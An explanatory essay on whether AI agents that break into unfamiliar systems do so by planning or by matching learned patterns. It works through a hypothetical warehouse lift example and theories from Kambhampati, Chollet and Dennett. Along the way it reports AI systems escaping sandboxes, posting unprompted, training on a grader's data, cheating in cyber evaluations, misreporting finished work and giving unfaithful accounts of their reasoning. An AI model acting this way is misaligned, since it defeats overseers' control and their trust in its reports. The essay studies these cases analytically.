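# Does finding weaknesses in an unfamiliar system and reporting on it show that an AI model can plan?

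## The question and the terms it depends on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model offered only to selected partners, describes a behavioral test of an earlier version of the model. (A system card is a developer's report on what a model can do and what risks it carries.) A simulated user told the model to get out of a restricted test computer and contact the researcher running the test. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, described what it had done in posts on several obscure but public websites.

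Anthropic adds that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or any of the company's internal systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the posting, because the user had ordered the escape and the message. That distinction is useful, but the entry relies on Anthropic's account and adds no new evidence.

AI models can now enter computer systems that nobody has shown them, find weaknesses and report how they did it. Some people think a model that does this must have explored the system, worked out how it behaves and planned its way to a goal. Others think it reused patterns from its training, which covered so much that few systems are really new to it. Much of the evidence comes from security testing, but the question is about how a model chooses its actions, so it also applies to other tasks, such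 as repairing lifts.

### How an agent works

A large language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program draws a token from that prediction, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text the model receives is called its context. A model that works only in this way can write about a computer system but has no way to test it.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe how such a model becomes an agent. The model writes text in a fixed format that names an action (a "tool", such as running a command) and what to apply it to. A separate program carries out the action, adds the result to the context and passes the longer context back to the model, which chooses again. In the design described in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a reply that calls no tool ends the task and serves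 as the agent's report on how the task went. The model generates this report by prediction, as it does everything else it writes, and nothing in the basic loop checks the report.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools and memory and controls what input the model receives at each step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) quotes a blunt definition from V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain: "If you're not the model, you're the harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers use a separate word, "scaffold", for the parts that engineers put together before the run starts.

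The harness matters because the model's weights stay fixed during use. If an agent finds at step 3 that a door is locked and acts on this at step 40, the harness must have kept that fact in the context. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. The program also draws tokens at random, so the same starting point can lead to different runs, and a single episode like the escape doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

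An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and chooses again. Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps in an environment, choosing and revising actions by their expected results. Being an agent does not show that a model has this ability. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by its loop with the environment and states that hand-written rules could run that loop just as well as a language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns "the planning and reasoning about the task" to the model and the handling of actions to the harness. This is a reasonable way to divide work between two pieces of software, but it is not evidence that the model plans, because it takes the planning for granted.

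While the agent works, the harness records its actions in a log, which the model does not write. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the log from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In their example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The UK's AI Security Institute reads logs as well as counting successes, partly because a bug in a test can stop an agent that would otherwise have solved it.

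A self-report is anything the agent says about its own actions or reasons, including its closing message and the reasoning the model writes out between actions. Logs usually contain this reasoning. They are good evidence that the model wrote those words at that step, but no evidence that the words are true. A self-report is accurate if its claims match what the agent did.

### A warehouse with unlabelled controls

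A simulated warehouse can help define the remaining terms. It has a lift, three gates that open onto the lift shaft, and a panel of twelve unlabelled controls. One control moves the lift, three open the gates, and the other eight work lights, belts and fans. Each gate has a safety interlock, a device that should keep the lift still while that gate is open. The interlock on gate 2 is faulty. An agent can press one control at a time, read a line of text that gives the positions of the lift and the gates, and reset the simulation at any time. Its task is to find the faulty interlock and then explain how it found it.

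Suppose the agent opens gate 2, presses the lift control, sees the lift move and names the right interlock. It could have reached this result in at least three ways.

The agent could have found the fault without understanding the system, by trying every ordered pair of different controls. Twelve controls give only 132 such pairs, and one of them exposes the fault.

The model could have used a learned heuristic, a rule acquired in training for responding to a kind of situation without working out the consequences. If it trained on many exercises about lifts and gates, it might have picked up the habit of opening each gate in turn and trying the lift.

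The AI model could instead have planned. Planning means choosing an action by using some model of the environment to work out what that action and later ones would lead to. A planning agent would press a few controls to learn what they do, then predict that a working interlock will keep the lift still while a gate is open. It would then open a gate and call the lift because it had worked out that doing so would test the prediction.

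The internal representation that supports such predictions is a world model, which can be simpler than the phrase may suggest. Marlos Machado, in a University of Alberta course on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), counts anything that lets an agent predict the results of its actions as a model. For the warehouse, a list of which control moves which part and the rule that open gates block the lift would be enough. The model can be incomplete and need not look like a map, but the agent's choices must depend on it, which is hard to establish from outside.

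A system can plan without anyone building a world model into it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with no explicit world model in its design, formed plans internally, and that altering those plans could steer the agent.

### Planning and pattern matching

Sceptics call the rival explanation pattern matching, which means producing behaviour based on its similarity to training examples. Most people who use the phrase don't define it much further. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for instance, contrasts retrieving responses by their surface features with adapting flexibly. Because no one specifies how close the similarity has to be, almost any success can count as a match to something.

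In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching precisely enough to test. Their learner sees short sequences of symbols and must give the right answer to each. Two fragments of a sequence are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other left the answer unchanged in every comparison the training data allowed, and the data allowed at least *k* such comparisons. The learner can answer a new sequence if a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments turns it into a familiar one. The coverage of the training data is the set of all sequences that can be made familiar this way. Pattern matching, on this definition, is generalization inside the coverage, and anything a learner reliably gets right outside it needs another explanation.

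Chang and his co-authors then trained small GPT-2-type models on artificial tasks stripped of other regularities. On sequences outside the coverage, the models stayed at chance, about one right answer in fifty, however long they trained. Inside the coverage, they learned sequences with more supporting comparisons sooner, and they lagged on those with few even after long training.

In the warehouse example, an agent that has seen gates and shutters behave alike on a thousand panels can handle a new panel by treating its shutters as gates, without having to predict anything about this particular lift. If no chain of such substitutions connects the new panel to anything in training, matching cannot explain the agent's success. The definition is hard to apply to the systems that people argue about. It covers sequences of fixed length and a training set that the experimenter can list, whereas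 Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview on a proprietary mixture of public, private and synthetic data. Nobody outside the company can compute the coverage of that data, and probably nobody inside can either.

Two models can also produce similar outputs by different processes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test in which a model must complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" changed the line. Nainani and colleagues call this planning only if some internal feature points to the later word and suppressing that feature early changes the words leading up to it as well as removing the word itself. They gave the same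 couplet to a small model, Gemma-2-2B, which found a rhyme ("habit") but did not meet both requirements at any point in the line. It seems to have settled on the rhyme only at the last word. Choosing a rhyme six words ahead is much easier than crossing a computer network, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that a correct output can be insufficient to tell whether a model planned it.

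Changing the situation can sometimes show whether behavior comes from planning or habit. In one such test, outcome devaluation, researchers make a learned goal worthless and check whether the subject stops taking the action that reached it.

### Unfamiliar systems and contamination

The pattern-matching explanation gets weaker as the system becomes less familiar. An unfamiliar system is one whose layout, rules or flaws could not have appeared in the model's training data. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, since the warehouse panel might have wiring that is not in the training data and still follow a rule (no lift while a gate is open) that will have appeared there many times for any model.

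This difference appeared in outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The testers used private simulated networks whose layouts were new to the model, but they included common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model was the first to complete one of these networks from end to end. In a harder test, on a restricted computer that was properly configured and had current patches, it found no new flaws. Anthropic warns that the results are a lower bound, since performance was still improving at the limit on how much text the model could process. The results date from April 2026 and may not hold for later models.

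A system that looks unfamiliar to a model may not be, because the test may be contaminated. Contamination means that a test's content or answers are in the training data or within the agent's reach during the test. The second kind occurred in one of Anthropic's evaluations, where the task was to build a forecasting model. Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use for marking and trained on it.

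### Four claims in one

The headline claim, that an AI model broke into an unfamiliar system and explained how, contains four claims:

1. The agent found a real weakness.
2. It did so without human direction.
3. It did so by planning.
4. Its report is accurate.

Any of them can be false while the others are true, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Testing a suspected weakness can settle whether it is real. In the Mythos Preview test, the researcher received the message, so there was a way out. The warehouse simulation's builders know which interlock they broke.

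Human direction is a matter of degree. The simulated user supplied the goal of getting out, but the model chose the steps and added the posting itself. Closer inspection can show that a model acted less independently than it first seemed. Anthropic staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

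Neither finding settles whether the agent planned. A sceptic can accept that the escape was real and that the model chose every step, and still attribute each choice to learned heuristics. Anthropic assumes a purpose when it describes the posting as an "effort to demonstrate its success", but whether the agent had that purpose is part of the dispute.

In describing the episode, Anthropic does not say whether the account the model posted was correct. Mythos Preview sometimes gets such reports wrong. In another session, it told a user that a training run had reached its full target and finished. When the user doubted this, the model checked again and found that it had mistaken the target figure for the progress made.

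It is tempting to treat a clear and correct report as a sign that the agent knew what it was doing. The warehouse shows why the two come apart:

| | Report matches the log | Report does not match the log |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent planned** | It predicts that the lift should stay still, opens gate 2 to test this, and lists the controls it pressed. | It makes the same test, then writes that it also checked gate 3, which it never opened. |
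| **Agent did not plan** | It follows a habit of opening gates and trying the lift, and lists the controls it pressed. | It follows the same habit, then writes that it repeated the test to be sure, which it did not. |

The two agents whose reports match the log could have pressed the same controls in the same order and written identical lists. Writing the summary is a separate task, so a planner may do it carelessly and misreport what it did. An agent without a plan can still report correctly by copying its past actions from its context.

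The agents might also explain why they pressed each button, but a log of button presses cannot confirm those explanations. A self-report is faithful if it names the actual causes of the behaviour. Gunsilius and colleagues tested something close to this by resetting coding agents and rerunning them on altered versions of the same data. Some agents said they did not choose their statistical analysis by how the results looked, but the reruns showed a strong preference for analyses with significant results.

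## The view that success comes from matching learned patterns

Most sceptics accept that agents find real weaknesses and dispute only the explanation. The best-known label for their view, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data by probability, without reference to meaning. It covered models that only produced text. Agents also act, so the label fits them less well. Sceptics have since made more specific claims, which are harder to answer.

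### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) makes the central claim in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*: language models perform what he calls approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of many texts. It can therefore produce passages that nobody wrote and can also fail to reproduce a text it saw in training.

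He compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have shown how the first candidates reasoned, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model can study far more of these lists than any person. His group found that GPT-4 did much worse on planning problems when the objects and actions had meaningless names. However, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that newer models cope far better with such relabelling.

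On this view, an AI agent probing a computer network draws on the many published accounts of people probing systems, including reports of flaws, walkthroughs of practice exercises, and listings of commands with their results. Most networks run the same few operating systems, web servers and databases, and their owners make the same mistakes, so an account of one network is often a rough guide to the next. A model that blends these accounts fluently will write commands that look like an investigation. It will list the machines, note an old version of some program, try the flaw usually found in that version, and move on. Each command is only a likely continuation of the text so far, but that text includes actual results from the machines being probed.

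A large model's training data very likely contains many such accounts. But outsiders can't check how closely the accounts resemble a given network, so the argument shows only that matching learned patterns could have produced the success, not that it did.

### Guessing with a checker

Recombined accounts will often be wrong, so a sceptic has to explain why agents still succeed. One answer comes from Kambhampati, who thinks models are good at proposing solutions but poor at checking them. He recommends pairing them with an outside program that tests their proposals. He also points out that when models seem to correct themselves, a simulator is sometimes doing the checking.

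An agent testing a computer can often see whether an attempt worked, as when a password is accepted or rejected. Suppose an agent needs 40 correct steps and has 10 options at each. If the computer shows at once whether a step helped, and mistakes do no harm, trying the options one by one takes at most 400 attempts and requires no foresight. In real systems, some steps prove useful only much later and some mistakes lock the agent out. The explanation works well for the parts of a task where feedback is quick, and less well as the delay grows.

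Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, has moved towards this account. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), he wrote that whether agents blunder mostly depends on what they happen to mimic, and that a task with many steps has many chances for error. If nothing catches the errors, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 40 steps correctly in about 13% of runs.

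By August 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Marcus had to explain their success. In Brangham and Norris's PBS interview, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), he agreed that the systems were getting stronger and pointed to the loops that make them retry until they get things right. He still held that they do not comprehend what they are doing. As evidence, he said that no one can just tell them not to steal credentials and have them understand. But this is evidence about following instructions, and an agent could plan well towards a goal while ignoring a rule it had been given.

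Marcus also gives some of the credit to ordinary software. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said in November that companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and don't like to admit it. The article cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop. We can learn little about planning from this figure because it leaves out the model, which by Infobae's own description supplies the expertise. If the infrastructure doesn't choose the agent's next action, its share of the code has no bearing on how the agent makes that choice.

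### Written plans as more text

The reasoning in an agent's log often reads like planning. In the warehouse, the model might write that it will open gate 2 because a working interlock should hold the lift still. A sceptic would say that this text also comes from learned patterns. People write "wait" and "aha" when they work things out, so models trained on human writing will produce these phrases whether or not the phrases serve the same purpose for models as they do for people.

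Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, support this with experiments on mazes. They trained models on examples that each contained a maze, the working of a standard search procedure called A\*, and the path that A\* found. Because A\* follows fixed rules, a program can check whether a model's working is valid. The validity of the working was only weakly related to whether the path was correct, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

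They then trained more models on examples in which the working belonged to a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as before, or more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped working, which suggests that consistency across the examples mattered more than whether the working made sense. In another test, a model trained on complicated mazes was given an open field with no walls. A\* would have needed almost no work to solve it, but the model often wrote extremely long working and failed.

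These results show that a model can benefit from writing out its working even when the working is nonsense. They don't show that an agent's written plan has no effect on what it does, because a model that has learned one puzzle in one format is very different from an agent that can run commands. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers an intermediate reading, in which the written working carries the state of a computation from one prediction to the next, but not necessarily through what the words mean in English. A plan in the log could then strongly affect what the agent does and still mislead anyone who reads it.

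Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They treat a tool call differently, as a commitment to the outside world that the tool must be able to process and that may be impossible to undo. So their argument rules out the written plan as evidence of planning but leaves the sequence of actions for separate study. They also exclude after-the-fact explanations, and note that when people give such explanations, these may reveal little about how those people reached a result.

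### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

If matching and planning can both explain a success, sceptics say that matching should be the default. This principle comes from the study of animals. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recounts that in 1882 the naturalist George Romanes described scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge after a failed hunt. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan responded in the 1890s with what is now known as Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it.

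Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it push its head between the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch, and had watched the habit form from there. A passer-by who hadn't seen this might have thought the dog understood latches.

The usual cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in 1907 that Hans did well only if the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. People moved very slightly as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them move.

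Kambhampati sees the same Clever Hans effect when a person keeps prompting a model until its answer is right, since the person supplies the knowledge of when to stop. This version of the objection does not apply to an agent that works without a person. The computer's error messages are a poor parallel to the cues from Hans's questioner, though a sceptic could compare them. The questioner gave away the answer, whereas a refused password shows only that one guess was wrong, and a human investigator would use that information too.

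Morgan's canon is a starting point for an investigation. Pfungst settled the case of Hans with experiments, not with a general preference for simple explanations. Morgan later added that his rule allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. It is also unclear which explanation is simpler for a language model. Applying a habit takes less machinery than planning, but enough habits to handle every sort of network might be harder to learn than one general procedure for predicting what an action will do.

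### Block's lookup machine

The other principle is that behaviour alone, however good, can't show what kind of process produced it. It comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A team of people writes out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores them. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line, so its replies are always sensible. Block argues that all the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the conversations.

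The same holds for actions. A table that lists a good next command for every possible history of commands and results would issue the same commands as a planner.

The standard reply is that such a table would be too large to exist. An agent that takes 40 steps with 10 options at each can follow 10^40 different sequences. Which of them works depends on the system, so a table that covered every possible system would need all of them. *Infini-gram* (2024) extended a model that looks up earlier text to a trillion (10^12) tokens. Even if a new 40-step sequence began at every token, that text would contain only one in every 10^28 of the sequences required.

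The figure of 10^40 overstates the case for the reply, because real systems resemble one another and many sequences would work equally well. Even if this cuts the number by a factor of a trillion trillion, 10^16 sequences remain, which is ten thousand times more than the text could hold. Lookup of whole sequences therefore cannot explain any real agent's performance, unless the model had already encountered the test system.

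Block anticipated the objection about size. His conclusion about behaviour requires only that the machine be possible in principle, and calculations of its size don't rule that out.

### Short templates

A sceptic can argue that the model combines short learned routines rather than recalling whole sequences. Suppose each routine has four steps, such as opening a gate, calling the lift, reading the display and closing the gate. With 10 options at each step, there are 10^4, or 10,000, possible routines. Ten routines in a row make 40 steps, and there are 10,000^10, or 10^40, ways to choose them. A model that has learned the 10,000 routines can therefore generate all the 40-step sequences that were too many to store in the table.

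Oral poetry offers a similar example. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, describe singers in 1930s Yugoslavia who could perform epics for many hours without having memorised them. The singers remixed stock scenes and formulas, so no two performances were the same. Farrell and Shalizi think that language models work in a comparable way and that agents then act the story out. They reject the parrot label and so don't side with the sceptics, but their example shows how much new, coherent material can come from familiar parts. Chang and colleagues formally defined a related process, the swapping of equivalent fragments.

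The hard part is now choosing the template, because the agent has to pick one routine out of 10,000 at each of the ten joins. The agent is matching patterns if it picks by how closely the present situation resembles situations in training, but if it works out what each routine would lead to, it is planning in larger units, like a traveller who plans a journey as a train ride and then a taxi. The template version is therefore an alternative to planning only if the agent picks by resemblance. It also needs some limit on how abstract a template can be, because otherwise "Do whatever would reveal the most about the system" could count as a template, and it would fit any success.

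If the template version, with those limits, is right, success should depend on how common the parts are and hardly at all on whether the layout is new. Claude Mythos Preview's results fit this, since it succeeded on a new network with common weaknesses and failed on a fully patched computer. But a model that plans might have produced the same results, because a patched computer has fewer weaknesses to find. A better test would keep the difficulty constant and vary only how rare the parts are.

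The template version also predicts that agents will have trouble when the steps of a task interfere with one another. Kambhampati distinguishes knowing what actions do from assembling them into a plan in which one step doesn't spoil another. Suppose that gate 3 in the warehouse jams open once anyone opens it. An agent runs its four-step routine on gate 3 and then on gate 2. The lift stays still both times, so the agent wrongly concludes that the faulty interlock on gate 2 works. An agent that was planning, and had seen the gate jam, would work out that gate 3's interlock now holds the lift whatever happens at gate 2, and would reset the simulation before going on. If templates explain agents' success, failures should rise with the number of such interactions in a task, and length by itself should matter less.

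On this view, templates should also influence what an agent reports. Published reports of investigations usually say that the investigator repeated the test to confirm the result. An agent that writes from a template should tend to say this whether or not it repeated anything, so its errors should tend to match what such reports normally contain.

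## The view that success shows agentic capability

The owner of the warehouse doesn't care whether the agent planned or used templates, as long as it finds the faulty interlock. Most organisations that test AI models take the same position, counting whatever a system can reliably bring about as a capability, regardless of the process. People who think an agent's success shows agentic capability often start from this idea, but they need other arguments to show that the agent can plan.

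### Capability as reliable success

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, expresses capability as a predicted success rate, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and records how long the successful attempts take. An agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

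METR mostly ignores how the agent chose its actions, but it does look for runs in which the agent exploited the test to get its score, and rescores them. Other testers also have a problem with cheating. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

UK AISI also wants to know the most that anyone could get out of a model. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends that testers improve the prompts, supply tools, pick the best of several answers and have copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such help raised performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have. A test without a good harness of this kind would underestimate the risk, because a criminal can build one too. This is true even if, as a sceptic might complain, the harness accounts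 for much of the model's success.

This notion of capability is enough for judging risk and usefulness. If an agent breaks into a company's network, the company suffers the same loss whether the agent planned the attack or relied on pattern matching.

The notion of agentic capability is less helpful for predicting how an agent will do on tasks unlike those in the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and agents do worse on messier work. Even on tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. To predict which group a new task will fall into, we need some idea of how the agent works. An agent that plans should fail when the consequences of its actions are hard to work out, while one that matches patterns should fail when parts of the task are rare in its training data.

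The figures are rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Even a precise success rate wouldn't show how the agent chose its actions.

### How much the agent already knew

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a stricter standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the move paired with it. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalize.

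When a person plays chess well, we can infer some general ability, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't make the same inference about a machine that may have acquired the skill in some other way.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights that he gives to different tasks, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

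and the system's intelligence is the average over many tasks. To define the terms, he uses algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and M the system before it starts on the task. H(S | M) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult M. Then

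priors = (H(S) − H(S | M)) / H(S)

which is the share of the solution that the system already contains. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning the task, again as a share of H(S). Generalization difficulty is the share of S still missing when we have both M and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

For an agent in an unfamiliar system, M is the fully trained model. Everything it learned in training counts as priors, and what it learns by probing the system counts as experience.

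Suppose S takes 1,000 bits for the warehouse. Agent A trained on thousands of similar panels, so it lacks only 50 of those bits. Its priors are 0.95 and its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.05, so its maximum score for perfect skill (counted as 1) is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. Agent B had no lifts in its training and lacks 600 bits. Its priors are 0.4 and its generalization difficulty can be as high as 0.6, so its maximum score is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Even if both agents pressed the same controls and found the same fault, A's success would count for very little.

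This is the best answer to the sceptic's point about training data. It discounts a success to the extent that training can explain it. No general procedure can compute H, so experimenters can't use the definition to score a real agent, but they can use it to decide what to hold constant and what to vary.

METR reports that agents finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They look fewer things up and often write the code in one go. On Chollet's account, that looks like the result of a lot of prior knowledge, which would make the speed weaker evidence of agentic capability.

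Efficient learning, however, is different from planning. A lift engineer who plans every step of inspecting a familiar lift learns almost nothing new, so she would score badly on a measure of learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills but accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Similarly, success with little prior knowledge seems to be evidence of planning, because stored responses explain it badly, but success with extensive prior knowledge isn't evidence against planning.

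### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to attribute goals and beliefs to a system without first looking inside it. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, if this predicts the system's behaviour better than any other description that takes similar effort to use, the system has those goals and beliefs.

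Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a belief is a plain internal fact, like having a virus, with the view that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. His own position, quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, draws on both. He holds that beliefs are objective, but that we can detect them only by using the intentional stance to predict behavior, and can confirm them only by the success of that strategy.

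In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains how a pattern can be objective in this sense. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with some stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one ever thinks of that description.

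The same test can be applied to a log of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 presses over many runs in the warehouse. With twelve controls, a full list of the presses takes about 3,600 bits. Suppose 100 bits are enough to describe the agent's goal (to find a faulty interlock) and its beliefs about the panel, and that this description narrows each press to two equally likely controls. Recording which of the two it pressed takes one more bit per press, for a total of 1,100 bits. Describing the agent as following a habit might take only 60 bits and predict the presses equally well, for a total of 1,060. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, and the habit gives a slightly shorter description.

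If the agent is then given a second kind of panel, where the old habit no longer predicts what it does, the sceptic has to add another habit, and describing the habits now takes 120 bits. The description of the agent's goal may need little or no addition if the agent is still looking for a faulty interlock and updates its beliefs as it goes. The difference in length grows with each new kind of panel. Success across varied systems can therefore favour the goal over the habits as an explanation, which a single success can't do.

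*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanical account covers everything it does. An agent that finds faults in lifts, databases and payroll systems by different means has a much better claim to having goals.

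The objection that a language model "only predicts the next token" doesn't refute Dennett, because a complete lower-level account of a system doesn't make a higher-level description of it false. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University course page, reproduces his story about Martians who know so much physics that they can predict the stock market's closing figures from the movements of particles. They can do this without thinking of brokers as wanting anything, but Dennett holds that they would still be missing something real.

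Passing Dennett's test is weaker evidence of how an agent produces its behavior. Block's lookup machine would pass because it behaves exactly as a thinking speaker would. Someone who accepts Dennett's view can therefore say that an agent has goals and beliefs without knowing whether it works out where its actions will lead.

### The argument from correction

Another argument is more directly about the process of finding weaknesses. In an unfamiliar system, most first attempts fail, and the agent can't know in advance which ones will, so it can't simply carry out a stored sequence of actions. It has to change what it does in response to the failures, and according to this argument, that requires having hypotheses about the system and revising them.

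Long tasks seem to require planning most. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical task of several hours is more like repairing a complex program, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

In the warehouse, an agent that tries ordered pairs of controls at random, without repeating any, will need about 66 pairs on average, or 133 presses. An agent that uses hypotheses can first press each control once, resetting in between. It learns from these 12 presses that eight controls affect neither the lift nor the gates, which leaves only 12 of the 132 pairs to try. If it then hypothesizes that an open gate should stop the lift from moving, it only needs to try the three pairs in which a gate is followed by the lift. It will find the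 fault within 18 presses.

The log could also contain more specific evidence. Suppose the lift stays still when gate 1 is open, and the agent then closes the gate and calls the lift again. The second call is useful only for finding out whether the interlock stopped the lift or the lift was broken all along, because a call can't expose a faulty interlock when every gate is closed.

Abandoned hypotheses are useful evidence too. An agent that sees the lift move with gate 2 open might suppose that one broken interlock serves all three gates. If so, the lift should also move with gate 1 open. When it doesn't, the agent should drop the hypothesis and every conclusion that depended on it, including any about gate 3, which it now has to test separately.

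Reusing a discovered rule in a new place would be even stronger evidence. Suppose the lift in this warehouse ignores all calls while a certain belt is running, and no training text mentions this. The agent works out the rule and later enters a second warehouse where the same rule holds but the panel is arranged differently. If it finds the belt control and stops the belt before it tests any gate, it has carried over the rule, because the new panel requires different button presses. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games without instructions, requires this kind of reuse by making later levels depend on combinations of what the player learned in earlier ones.

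Reports of real incidents seldom give this much detail. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, cites researchers who describe a July 2026 operation in which AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems and changed tactics when they met obstacles. Changing tactics is a kind of correction, but an agent working through a fixed list would also have done so at each obstacle.

### Ruling out trial and error

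Responding to feedback does not by itself show that a model can plan, because trial and error also uses feedback, as when Morgan's dog learned to open the gate.

Counting actions can help show whether an agent succeeded through blind search. If it reliably needs 18 presses where blind search needs 133, it isn't searching blindly. ARC-AGI-3 scores systems by comparing how many actions they and people need in a game that is new to them. Its developers also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that no level after the first could be beaten by luck.

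Blind search takes even more tries when feedback is delayed. The 40-step task that took at most 400 tries with a signal after every step may take 100,000 if the signal comes only after every fourth step, because there are then ten blocks of 10,000 possible sequences each. An agent that finishes in a few hundred tries must be narrowing the options some other way.

The most direct test is whether a result changes how the agent chooses among actions it hasn't tried. In simple trial and error, a failure makes the agent less likely to repeat that action and has no effect on the others. But once an agent has learned that control 4 works a fan, it should rule out all 22 ordered pairs that include control 4 without trying any of them. To do this, it needs some record of what the control does and has to use that record when choosing. On Machado's broad definition, that is already a model, though a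 very small one.

A sceptic can still reply that the agent learned a routine for investigating: press everything once, ignore whatever has no effect on the target, and test the rest in combination. A model could easily have picked up this ordinary advice in training. The routine would produce the run of 18 presses and the skipped pairs. Adding a rule to check that the equipment works before blaming the safety device would even produce the call to the lift with every gate closed.

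In this reply, the sceptic concedes that the agent is not replaying a stored sequence or guessing until something works, since it uses facts about this particular warehouse that it learned during the run. The sceptic now denies only that the agent uses those facts to work out consequences. To settle that, an experimenter needs cases where the routine and a correct prediction would lead to different presses, as they do when gate 3 jams open.

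## Views that reject a choice between the two

A test that separates routine from planning, like the jammed gate, works only if an agent must be doing one or the other. Some people think an agent might do something in between. Others object that behaviour can't show whether an agent is planning, that planning isn't what makes something an agent, or that people would fail the same test.

### Planning and habit as ends of a scale

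*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes two standard ways to choose an action in reinforcement learning. In both, the agent is in some state s (for instance, a particular arrangement of lift and gates), takes an action a, and arrives in a new state s′ with a reward R(s′). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, so later rewards count for less.

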